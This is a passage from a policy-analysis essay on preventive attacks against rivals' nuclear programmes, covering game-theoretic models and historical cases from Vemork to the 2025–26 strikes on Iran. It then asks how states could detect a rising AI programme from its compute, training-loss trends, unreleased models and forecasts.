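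An innocent rival would like to prove its innocence, but saying so may not help. Fearon shows that a listener learns nothing from an announcement if a state gives up nothing by making it and every type of state would benefit from making the same one. Opening the suspected sites to inspectors is more convincing, but a refusal is hard to interpret. In the model of Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), only the suspected state knows whether admitting inspectors would harm it a lot or a little. Its enemy has imperfect intelligence and must decide whether to strike if the state refuses inspection.

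The two kinds of mistaken attack have different causes. In Bas and Coe's 2016 model, the rival is trying to get the weapon, but the attacker misjudges its progress. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival may have no programme. Better information about progress would help prevent the first mistake, but it would help prevent the second only if it also showed whether a programme existed.

### More than two states

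When there are several states, the attacker also has to consider those that stay out of the fight. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) extends the bargaining model to any number of countries, whose military strength changes partly by chance. As in Powell's model, everyone is fully informed, so the theory covers shifting power but not hidden programmes.

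A third state can make an early attack less attractive by staying out of the war, because the fighting weakens both sides but not the bystander. If this added 0.6 to the declining state's losses in the earlier example, the right side of the inequality would rise from 0.19 to 0.25, just above the left side, and a bargain would again be possible. This is only a rough guide, since a third state would also change what each side could win. The declining state might also find an ally, which would make it stronger later and give it less reason to attack now.

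The bystander may share the attacker's fear, and then each would rather the other attacked. In the simple rule, suppose that two states face the same challenger, that each would lose 100 if it became dominant, and that a late attack cannot work. With q at 0.2, an early attack costs 10 and is worth 16 to a state acting alone, but only 3.2 if the other state is also going to attack. In one equilibrium, one state attacks while the other watches, but each would prefer to watch. If they cannot agree on who attacks and both randomise, each attacks 47 per cent of the time. Both attack in 22 per cent of cases, and neither does in 28 per cent.

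As the threat becomes more convincing, the likelier mistake changes from neither state attacking to both attacking. With q at 0.5, each state attacks 94 per cent of the time. They almost never both hold back, but in 88 per cent of cases both attack, although each would have been better off leaving the attack to the other.

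## How have states treated rivals' early weapons programmes?

States have often considered attacking rivals' nuclear programmes but have rarely done so in peacetime. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The next peacetime attacks on that scale came in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Nuclear programmes provide the best historical evidence of how states act against a capability that does not yet exist, because a bomb takes years to build and rivals often learn of the work long before it succeeds.

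### Attacks considered and attacks made

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. The use of force counts as an attack only if a government approved it and meant it to delay the target's development of nuclear weapons. A state seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised a strike that never took place, asked another country to join a strike, or argued for one in private.

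Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* also surveys most of these cases. If allies are counted as a single attacker, it describes five pairs of states before 2001 in which one attacked the other's nuclear programme. Four pairs were already at war when the attacks began: the Allies and Germany, Iran and Iraq (counted twice because each bombed the other), and the United States and Iraq in 1991. The fifth attack was Israel's raid on Iraq. In seven other pairs, a state considered an attack but held back.

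| State that held back | Target | Date | What it considered | Known reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Israel's Dimona plant | 1967 | Destroying it, possibly with Soviet help | Unclear |
| United States | China | 1961–64 | Bombing, or sabotage by Taiwanese agents | Military cost |
| Soviet Union | South Africa's Y Plant | 1970s | A strike with American help | Washington did not agree |
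| India | Pakistan's Kahuta plant | 1982–87 | A joint raid with Israel | Fear of condemnation, among others |
| Pakistan | Indian nuclear plants | 1984 | Raids in answer to an Indian attack | The Indian attack never came |
| South Korea | North Korea's Yongbyon site | 1991 | A raid | Unclear |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | Military action | Military cost, then a diplomatic deal |

Some of these states came close to attacking. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved plans to attack Kahuta, but India called off the raid at the last minute. William Perry, the US defence secretary in 1994, later said the United States had been prepared to risk war to stop North Korea.

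States probably held back even more often than this count shows, because an abandoned plan is much easier to keep secret than an air raid. Some of the cases had little to do with preventing a bomb. Bas and Coe drop Pakistan's plan from their version of the data because Pakistan was preparing to retaliate. They also drop the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which were meant to punish Iraq for breaking the terms imposed after the Gulf War.

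Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack another state's nuclear programme, or consider doing so, when they had a history of violent conflict with that state, when its government was highly autocratic, or when their foreign policy interests diverged. Algeria may have wanted a bomb, but Israel never raided its nuclear plants, which Fuhrmann attributes partly to the two countries never having fought a major war. Every non-nuclear state whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic, even though several democracies had considered or built bombs.

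Researchers who later reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code got the same estimate for past violent conflict, which was 2.8 times its standard error. The calculation is therefore sound, but it relies on few attacks, and Iraq was the target in three of the five pairs.

It is less clear whether fear of the consequences deters attacks. In a working version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) concluded that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deterred states from attacking. Yet Fuhrmann's survey names the military consequences as one reason the United States did not attack China and North Korea, and condemnation as one reason India did not attack Kahuta. These findings could both be true if hostility determines which states consider attacking and the consequences matter mainly in the final decision. There have been too few attacks to settle the question statistically.

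### Heavy water in Norway

In the Second World War, the Allies attacked Germany's nuclear programme, which turned out to be much less advanced than they feared. German physicists planned a reactor that would use heavy water to slow neutrons, so that natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Such a reactor could have produced plutonium for a bomb. The programme's only source of heavy water was the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway, so the Allies could disrupt the programme by attacking a single site.

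A British commando raid on the Vemork heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway failed in 1942. Norwegian commandos blew up the plant's heavy-water equipment in February 1943, but the Germans had it running again within months. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant, setting production back by a few months, according to Fuhrmann. When the Germans tried to move the remaining heavy water to Germany in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

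After the war, Allied investigators learned that Germany had never got a reactor to work. Allied attacks had reduced its supply of heavy water, but nobody can say how much they delayed a bomb that Germany was nowhere near building. The attacks were still reasonable given what the Allies knew at the time. A German bomb would have been a catastrophe, and because the two sides were already fighting an all-out war, the attacks added little risk of retaliation.

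### The United States and China

The Kennedy administration faced a much harder choice over China's nuclear programme, because the United States and China were at peace. It began a huge intelligence effort, according to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a study based on declassified documents. The National Security Archive (2001), the research group where Burr and Richelson both worked, reports that Kennedy and his top advisers considered bombing strikes and covert paramilitary operations. American officials also discussed preventive military action with senior Taiwanese officials. The options included tactical nuclear weapons.

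In July 1963, Kennedy had the diplomat Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about China's nuclear programme during talks in Moscow. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a joint military strike in mind or no definite plan. Khrushchev showed no interest. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

American officials had little doubt that China would build a bomb, but their view of how much it would matter changed. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would leave the United States free to respond to aggression in Asia much as before, and that even long-range missiles would not end China's basic inferiority. It predicted that China would go on causing border clashes and supporting revolutionary movements, and advised that "present policies require no change". According to the National Security Archive, the study also stated that a bomb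 would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its own territory.

Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, received the study favourably. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives it a great deal of credit. But the United States also had no Soviet partner and expected an attack to take a heavy military toll, so the study may only have strengthened an existing case for restraint. In terms of the simple rule for a single attacker, the probability of success, q, was close to one, but the United States did not attack because officials' estimate of the loss, L, had fallen.

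### The dispute over Osirak

Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, was officially civilian. France supplied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, monitored it. Israel had followed the programme closely since 1974, and in 1977 it proposed a joint strike to Iran, which was not interested. After Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, Iran bombed the reactor within days but did only minor damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, before it had started operating. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs".

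Colin Powell, Donald Rumsfeld and Dick Cheney later endorsed the view that the raid had probably spared the United States from facing a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. That view assumes that Iraq was already determined to build a bomb in 1981 and meant to use this reactor to do so.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer challenges this account. She argues that before the raid, Iraq was exploring its options without a determined weapons programme. The raid set off a far more focused secret effort, and by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a nuclear weapon.

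However, records captured in Iraq show that Saddam Hussein was talking in the late 1970s about a bomb as cover for a conventional war against Israel, so the ambition probably came before the raid. Iraq also lost its main supplier because of the attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, point out that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. Iraq then had to learn to enrich uranium largely on its own, which is slow and difficult.

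The raid could therefore have made Iraq try harder while closing its easiest route to a bomb. Nobody knows when Iraq would have had a weapon if the reactor had survived, so it is unclear whether the raid caused a net delay. The claim that the raid prevented an Iraqi bomb is less well supported than the claim that it delayed one. Bas and Coe follow the conventional wisdom that Iraq would have acquired nuclear weapons without the Gulf War. That war began because Iraq invaded Kuwait, and Israel could not have counted on that invasion in 1981.

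The move into secrecy also made the next attack harder. In 1991, American aircraft badly damaged some of Iraq's nuclear plants but left others untouched, partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

Israel's second raid, in September 2007, destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed the remains and never rebuilt the reactor. Its dependence on foreign help may partly explain why the strike did not provoke a more determined programme, as strikes on early programmes sometimes do.

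### Sabotage by computer

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz without a raid. The plant uses thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. The worm altered the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

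Iran was still some way from a bomb at the time. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped work on weapon design in 2003, but it kept enriching uranium, which could later provide the material for a weapon. Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009.

American officials estimated that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Outside analysts were more sceptical, because Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept rising during 2010. Even on the higher estimate, Stuxnet did not end the programme. It also killed nobody and did not start a war, which may be why the attackers chose it over bombing.

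### Iran since June 2025

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than press coverage implied. Almost every earlier strike had followed violence between attacker and target, but Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war. They also expected an attack to achieve little, since Iran had spread its facilities over many sites, might have hidden others, and had the experts to rebuild.

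Israel and Iran attacked each other directly in 2024, so by 2025 their first reason no longer applied. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reports that Israeli strikes in 2024 destroyed radars protecting Iranian nuclear sites and other targets. One strike also hit a building at Parchin where analysts suspected renewed weapons research. A larger attack became more likely after the direct conflict and easier without the radars.

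Iran had by then enriched uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. But American intelligence agencies told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb, and as far as they knew, it had not yet decided to make one.

Israel began its attack on Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Natanz, Isfahan and the underground plant at Fordo nine days later. President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a leaked preliminary assessment that they had delayed it by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years.

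The two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, lists many aims that Trump announced, including destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities, so the war was not only about preventing a bomb. The sides had a preliminary peace deal by mid-June, but the United States was striking Iran again in July. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that month that American analysts did not expect the strikes to soften Iran's demands.

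The US-Israeli campaign against Iran's nuclear sites has clearly done serious damage. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, told the UN Security Council in late October that inspectors had seen no repair or reconstruction at any of the damaged facilities since June 2025.

Iran's enriched uranium is the larger problem. The IAEA puts the stockpile of 60 per cent uranium at about 440 kilograms, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further, which could take only weeks with working centrifuges. According to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), experts believe that the bombing did not destroy the stockpile. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimates that between 265 and 287 kilograms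 may be buried at Isfahan, with up to 80 more at Fordo and the rest at Natanz. Most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranian staff can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

Nobody outside Iran can check these figures, because the IAEA has been unable to verify the stockpile since the American strikes of June 2025. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported a year later that inspectors still could not enter the affected sites. The lack of rebuilding at those sites is good news for the attackers only if Iran is not working elsewhere. In September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described new alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site that Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike.

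Fuhrmann and Kreps were therefore wrong to expect restraint but largely right about why bombing would fall short. The attacks have set Iran back, though nobody can yet measure by how much, and Iran still has the material that is hardest to make. It is too early to tell whether the attacks have also made Iran more determined to build a bomb, as Braut-Hegghammer argues the Osirak raid did in Iraq.

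### When the attacks came

Past conflict and autocracy help to explain which programmes states attack, but explain much less about when they attack. In Bas and Coe's model, attackers wait until a bomb seems imminent. Bas and Coe find that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most of the outcomes in the historical record.

Bas and Coe classify a programme as close to success if the intelligence estimate's most likely range for the time remaining began at four years or less. By this standard, they judge that the Soviet Union thought South Africa was close after 1976, when it detected the building of a test site. The Soviet Union seriously considered an attack but did not carry one out. The United States and Israel apparently thought Iran was close from 2003 until early 2005. Bas and Coe assume that at least one of the two states seriously considered an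 attack in those years, but neither attacked at the time. New information in 2005 led the United States to push its estimate back to 2010 at the earliest.

Israel raided the Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programmes early. Bas and Coe place both programmes in the first stage of development, because neither country had finished a reactor that could produce material for a bomb. They put Iran in the same stage in the 1980s, when Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr. By their classification, Israel's raids, the clearest peacetime attacks, came before a bomb was imminent.

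Israel's deadline was the start of the reactor, years before any bomb was possible, probably because a running reactor is much harder to attack. Bombing one could spread radioactive material over a wide area. A later attack would have had worse consequences and been less likely to work, so under the earlier rule, waiting for proof was worth less.

These raids didn't come at the first sign of a programme either. Israel had watched Iraq closely for seven years before destroying Osirak. The United States discovered the site of Syria's reactor in 2005, two years before Israel bombed it.

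There is little evidence of how close attackers thought their rivals were to a bomb, because most of their estimates are secret. Bas and Coe had only American intelligence estimates, so they assume, based on the state of the reactors, that Israel did not think Iraq or Syria was close. Begin's public warning suggests that he saw the threat as more urgent, but he was defending a raid and had reason to exaggerate.

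Early attacks have had the advantage of a concentrated target. Osirak in Iraq and al Kibar in Syria were each the centre of a programme, and a single raid destroyed each one. By 2025, Iran had several important sites, some deep underground, and a stockpile it could move. But early attacks are the hardest to justify under international law, because the danger is still distant. They may also make later attacks on other states harder, because Fuhrmann and Kreps think Iran spread out its facilities after seeing the attacks on Iraq and Syria.

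### Who attacked, and whom

States considering an attack repeatedly asked another state to help or to carry it out for them. Israel approached Iran about Iraq, the Soviet Union approached the United States about South Africa, and India sought Israel's help against Pakistan. In 2007, Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because an unannounced attack on a sovereign country "would create severe blowback".

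Israel, which felt the most threatened, acted alone against both Iraq and Syria. Contest theory would predict this when an attack benefits several states but only the attacker bears the burden. The Soviet Union and India both held back from attacking their rivals' programmes.

Attackers were usually much stronger than their targets, at least in the air. Iran and Iraq were more evenly matched, but they were already at war. Superior strength alone has not been enough to prompt an attack. The United States was far stronger than China in 1963 and North Korea in 1994, but it attacked neither because it expected the consequences of a limited strike to be too severe. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were less able to retaliate, and the raids on them did not lead to war.

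A few states have considered attacking rivals that already had nuclear weapons. Some American officials called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China's nuclear facilities during their border crisis in 1969. Neither country attacked. Germany is the only great power whose nuclear programme has come under attack, and the attackers were already at war with it.

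## Can a rising AI programme be recognised early, or hide its strength?

Rival states can see an AI programme's data centres going up years in advance, but its methods and best models are much easier to hide. Israel could watch Iraq build Osirak and knew roughly when the reactor would start. An AI programme has no single date like that, and forecasters have badly misjudged the pace of AI in general. A strong programme gains from hiding its strength if rivals would respond with sabotage, and from revealing it if they would give up.

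### Why an able player holds back

*Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (Ishida 2006, revised 2012) covers a contest in which ability is private, unlike in Gürtler and Münster's race. An able player who reveals their ability early risks sabotage later.

Two workers compete for a prize in each of two periods. Each is either more or less able and knows only their own ability. In each period, a worker can work, sabotage the other, or do neither. Sabotage is more burdensome than work and cancels the other's effort. Each worker sees how much the other produces but not how hard they try. The employer sees only who seems to have done better, which depends partly on luck.

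Suppose, for example, that an able worker produces 7 units with effort and 3 without, and a less able one produces 3 with effort and 1 without. A worker who leads by two units wins 60 per cent of the time, rising to 69 per cent with a lead of four and 76 per cent with a lead of six. Working reduces a worker's payoff by 7, and sabotage reduces it by 10.5. The table shows a less able worker's choices in the second period against a rival who is known to be able and is working.

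| Less able worker's choice | Output of each | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 against 7 | 24% |
| Work | 3 against 7 | 31% |
| Sabotage | 1 against 3 | 40% |

Working adds two units to the less able worker's output, while sabotage removes four from an able rival's. With a prize of 100, work raises the less able worker's expected winnings by 7 and takes effort worth 7, while sabotage raises them by 16 and takes effort worth 10.5. A smaller prize makes work not worth the effort, and a larger one makes sabotage even more attractive, so no prize will persuade this worker to work. Against another less able worker, sabotage and work each raise the chance of winning from 40 to 50 per cent, but work takes less effort, so only able workers attract sabotage.

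This leads to Ishida's impossibility result. If everyone works in the first period, the outputs reveal who is able, and whenever an able worker faces a less able one, the less able one will not work in the second. No pair of prizes can therefore get everyone to work in both periods. Let h be the able worker's output with effort, l the less able worker's output without effort, and m the output in between, which is the same for an idle able worker and a hard-working less able one. If G(x) is the chance of winning with a lead of x, and sabotage costs 1 + λ times as much as work, Ishida's condition is

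[G(h − l) − G(m − l)] / [G(m − l) − G(0)] > 1 + λ.

The left side is 1.6 in the example and the right side is 1.5.

An able worker can escape sabotage by doing nothing in the first period, because they would still produce 3 units, the same as a less able colleague who works hard. Ishida describes two ways for the employer to respond, and each wastes some effort.

- **Fast track.** The employer offers a large prize early and a small one later. With prizes of 76 and 44, and one worker in four able, everyone works in the first period. In the second, sabotage would bring in only about 7, so nobody bothers with it. Able workers carry on, but less able ones give up.
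- **Late selection.** The larger prize comes second, and able workers hide until then. With prizes of 70 and 95, an able worker would gain 6.3 by working in the first period but lose 6.4 in the second, because less able rivals would respond with sabotage. The able worker therefore stays idle at first, nobody learns anything, and everyone works in the second period.

In the example, late selection wastes less output than fast track because few workers are able enough to need their ability hidden. If more than a third were able, fast track would waste less. Hiding protects a strong player only if rivals don't already suspect its strength. If able workers are common enough, late selection fails entirely, because less able workers would assume that they faced an able rival and sabotage that rival without any evidence.

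No employer sets the prizes in a contest between states, but rivals would still have less to gain from later sabotage if an early lead decided most of what was at stake, as in the fast track. The model probably overstates how much progress a programme loses by hiding its strength. Ishida's able worker can look weak only by not working, whereas an AI programme can work at full speed and keep its results secret. It would lose sales and publicity, but not necessarily any research progress.

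### What rivals learn along the way

Besides holding back, players may help others early on, and even sabotage themselves, to avoid leading in the final stage. Gürtler and Münster (2013) derive this result in *Rational self-sabotage* by assuming that sabotage hurts its victim personally as well as lowering their output.

An organiser can remove the need to hide strength by keeping the standings secret. Gürtler and colleagues show that secrecy removes the penalty for leading early. The organiser can also conceal the number of players. *Disclosure policy in contests with sabotage and group size uncertainty* (Stäbler, 2025) studies this in a contest where everyone knows who might take part, but not who does.

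In theory, keeping the number of players secret leaves average effort and average sabotage unchanged but raises what the group produces. The gain comes almost entirely from players who turn out to have no rivals, because they still work hard when they don't know they are alone, and nobody sabotages them. Stäbler tested this with groups of three or five potential players. Secrecy raised the group's performance when a player's chance of being alone was 6, 32 or 56 per cent, but not when it was 0.4 per cent. Participants also sabotaged more than theory predicts in groups of three to five, so Stäbler questions Konrad's view that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. A state that does not know how many serious AI programmes it faces is in a similar position, and these results do not suggest that its uncertainty would make it sabotage less.

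A challenger that faces several rivals in turn has a further problem, because later rivals can learn about its strength from earlier results. *Signaling in dynamic contests with heterogeneous rivals* (Catepillán, Figueroa and Lemus, 2025) analyses a challenger that knows whether it is strong or weak and must compete against two rivals of known strength. Each contest is an all-pay auction for a prize of 1. If the contests happen in sequence, the second rival sees who won the first. The model has no sabotage, so a rival that expects a strong challenger can respond only by changing its effort.

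Suppose effort costs a strong challenger 60 per cent of what it costs a weak one. Against a strong rival, the strong challenger's expected payoff is 0.4 × (1 − q), where q is the probability the rival assigns to the challenger being strong. The payoff is therefore 0.4 if the rival is sure the challenger is weak and zero if the rival is sure it is strong. A weak challenger facing a weak rival benefits from seeming strong, because its expected payoff is 0.4 × q.

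A strong challenger can look weak only by losing the first contest, which is a large sacrifice. Catepillán and colleagues find that if one rival is strong and the other weak, the challenger always does better by facing both at once. If the rivals are equally strong, it may do better facing them either together or one at a time. If the contests must be in sequence, strong and weak challengers never reliably choose different orders, because the choice would reveal their strength. In the example, both types start with the weaker rival if the rivals believe the challenger has a 59 per cent chance or less of being strong, and with the stronger rival if they believe the chance is 65 per cent or more. Between those two figures, both types randomise. Applied to states, the result suggests that a country with a new technology may prefer to reveal it everywhere at once, because a limited first use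 would warn rivals it had not yet faced.

Revealing strength is sometimes better than hiding it. Ewerhart and Lareida's *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests* studies players who can choose to prove how strong they are. When one side is consistently the favourite, every player does so. The strongest kind of favourite reveals its strength to discourage the underdog, and the weakest kind of underdog reveals its weakness so that the favourite will make less effort. A favourite that stays silent then looks weaker than it might be, so the next strongest kind has a reason to reveal itself too. This model does not include sabotage either. If the underdog could attack instead of giving up, the favourite would have Ishida's reason to stay quiet.

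### Computing capacity

Data centres are the earliest signal of a large AI programme and the hardest to hide, because AI chips need a lot of power and cooling. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of China's largest. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the campus's capacity mainly from satellite images.

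They identified the cooling units on and around the buildings, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and worked out how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts. Others in the north of the campus looked nearly identical from above but had so few cooling towers that they probably contained no powerful AI chips. Water vapour over one tower and signs of turning fans suggested that some buildings were in operation.

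The images could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated that the three buildings already operating held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the 910B model. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity.

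Observers can also predict a programme's growth from construction. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. Chip supply is predictable too, because new factories take years to build. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028.

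But a country can also use chips located abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the capacity that China uses through foreign clouds at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, or about 12 Horingers, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Satellites cannot show who is renting a chip or why. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for a scheme to identify customers, because without one the US government cannot know how China is using this capacity.

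Capacity limits how many experiments and large training runs a programme can carry out, so a 14-fold gap between two sites matters. The gap is less informative about any one model. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, a site the size of Horinger would need about five weeks to perform 10²⁶ operations, more than Anthropic has used for most of its recent models.

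### Algorithms and training

That figure comes from Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading American AI company. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in models' capabilities to better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing it used to train its models.

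Satellite images can't reveal a better algorithm. Its developer can test it in small experiments long before using it to train a large model, and outsiders may learn of it only when that model is released, if at all. Algorithmic progress therefore predicts a later lead well for those who know about it but is little help to anyone else.

Developers track progress partly through pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This helps them forecast how strong the model will be after that stage. Companies rarely publish these figures, though OpenAI did in November 2026, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. But each company tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare only how fast the losses fall (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026).

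Loss also does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. The table lists four OpenAI models from Kaplan's comparison, as oaoage reports it. A higher index means a more capable model.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
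| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Anyone judging by loss alone would have picked GPT-4.5 as the strongest of the four models, although o1 and o3 were both more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers can change a model's measured loss by training it or formatting the test differently. A programme that expected rivals to watch its loss could use these methods to look weaker than it was.

### Sudden acceleration

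A sudden acceleration in progress might be the best warning that a programme is about to pull ahead. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, looked for one in OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The logarithm of perplexity, another way of expressing loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Outsiders learned of the change nine months later, and only because OpenAI chose to publish the data.

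They still disagree about what the faster rate means. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the company was largely catching up, and the faster rate may not last. Two broader measures of capability showed no such acceleration. METR researchers have suggested, only as a hypothesis, that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

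Researchers have also needed a long run of scores to confirm earlier changes in the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, based on about two years of results before that date and two years after. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

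An acceleration is also a poor guide to who will lead later. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the speed-up that year was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025, and the company then caught up and took the lead. A rival that had decided in early 2025 to stop OpenAI would have chosen the wrong company, although a foreign government might not have cared which of the two American companies was ahead.

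Better tests would be of limited help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) notes that no existing scale has equal steps, as a thermometer does. A ten-point gap on an index may be a small advantage at one level and a large one at another, so even accurate scores do not show when a lead has become too large to overcome.

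### Models that outsiders have not seen

An unreleased model is more direct evidence of strength than a data centre or a trend. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, their public models would become a worse guide to their strength.

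Such a model exists before any release, and the developer decides how much to disclose about it. It probably predicts a later lead better than the other signals, because the developer can already use it to help build the next model. The public cannot test it but may hear about it, as the Axios story shows. A foreign government would probably need spies or informants to learn more.

Even people with good access have trouble interpreting what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, explaining that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. An intelligence agency with a few stolen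 documents would presumably be even less sure.

Anthropic has proposed making some of this visible. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing capacity. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. A rival government would learn most from the measure of how much research AI does, but a company can stop reporting it at any time.

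### The record of AI forecasts

A state that acts early has to rely on forecasts of AI progress, and recent ones have been poor. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

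Some of the forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that the best model would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 per cent by September.

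These forecasts concerned the pace of AI as a whole, not which programme would lead. A government deciding whether to attack needs to predict the gap between two programmes, and an error that affects both equally may leave that gap unchanged. But the record suggests that a government would expect a dangerous capability to arrive later than it could, and so wait too long. After being surprised once, it could also overcorrect and attack a programme that was never going to lead. Eighteen months of errors, mostly in one direction, are not enough to predict which mistake it would make next.

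### Reasons to advertise

AI companies have strong reasons to show what they can do, because they need customers, investors and staff. Governments may want to look strong at home or discourage competitors. In September 2026, Huawei presented an accelerated plan for its future chips at its annual conference. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) nevertheless expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

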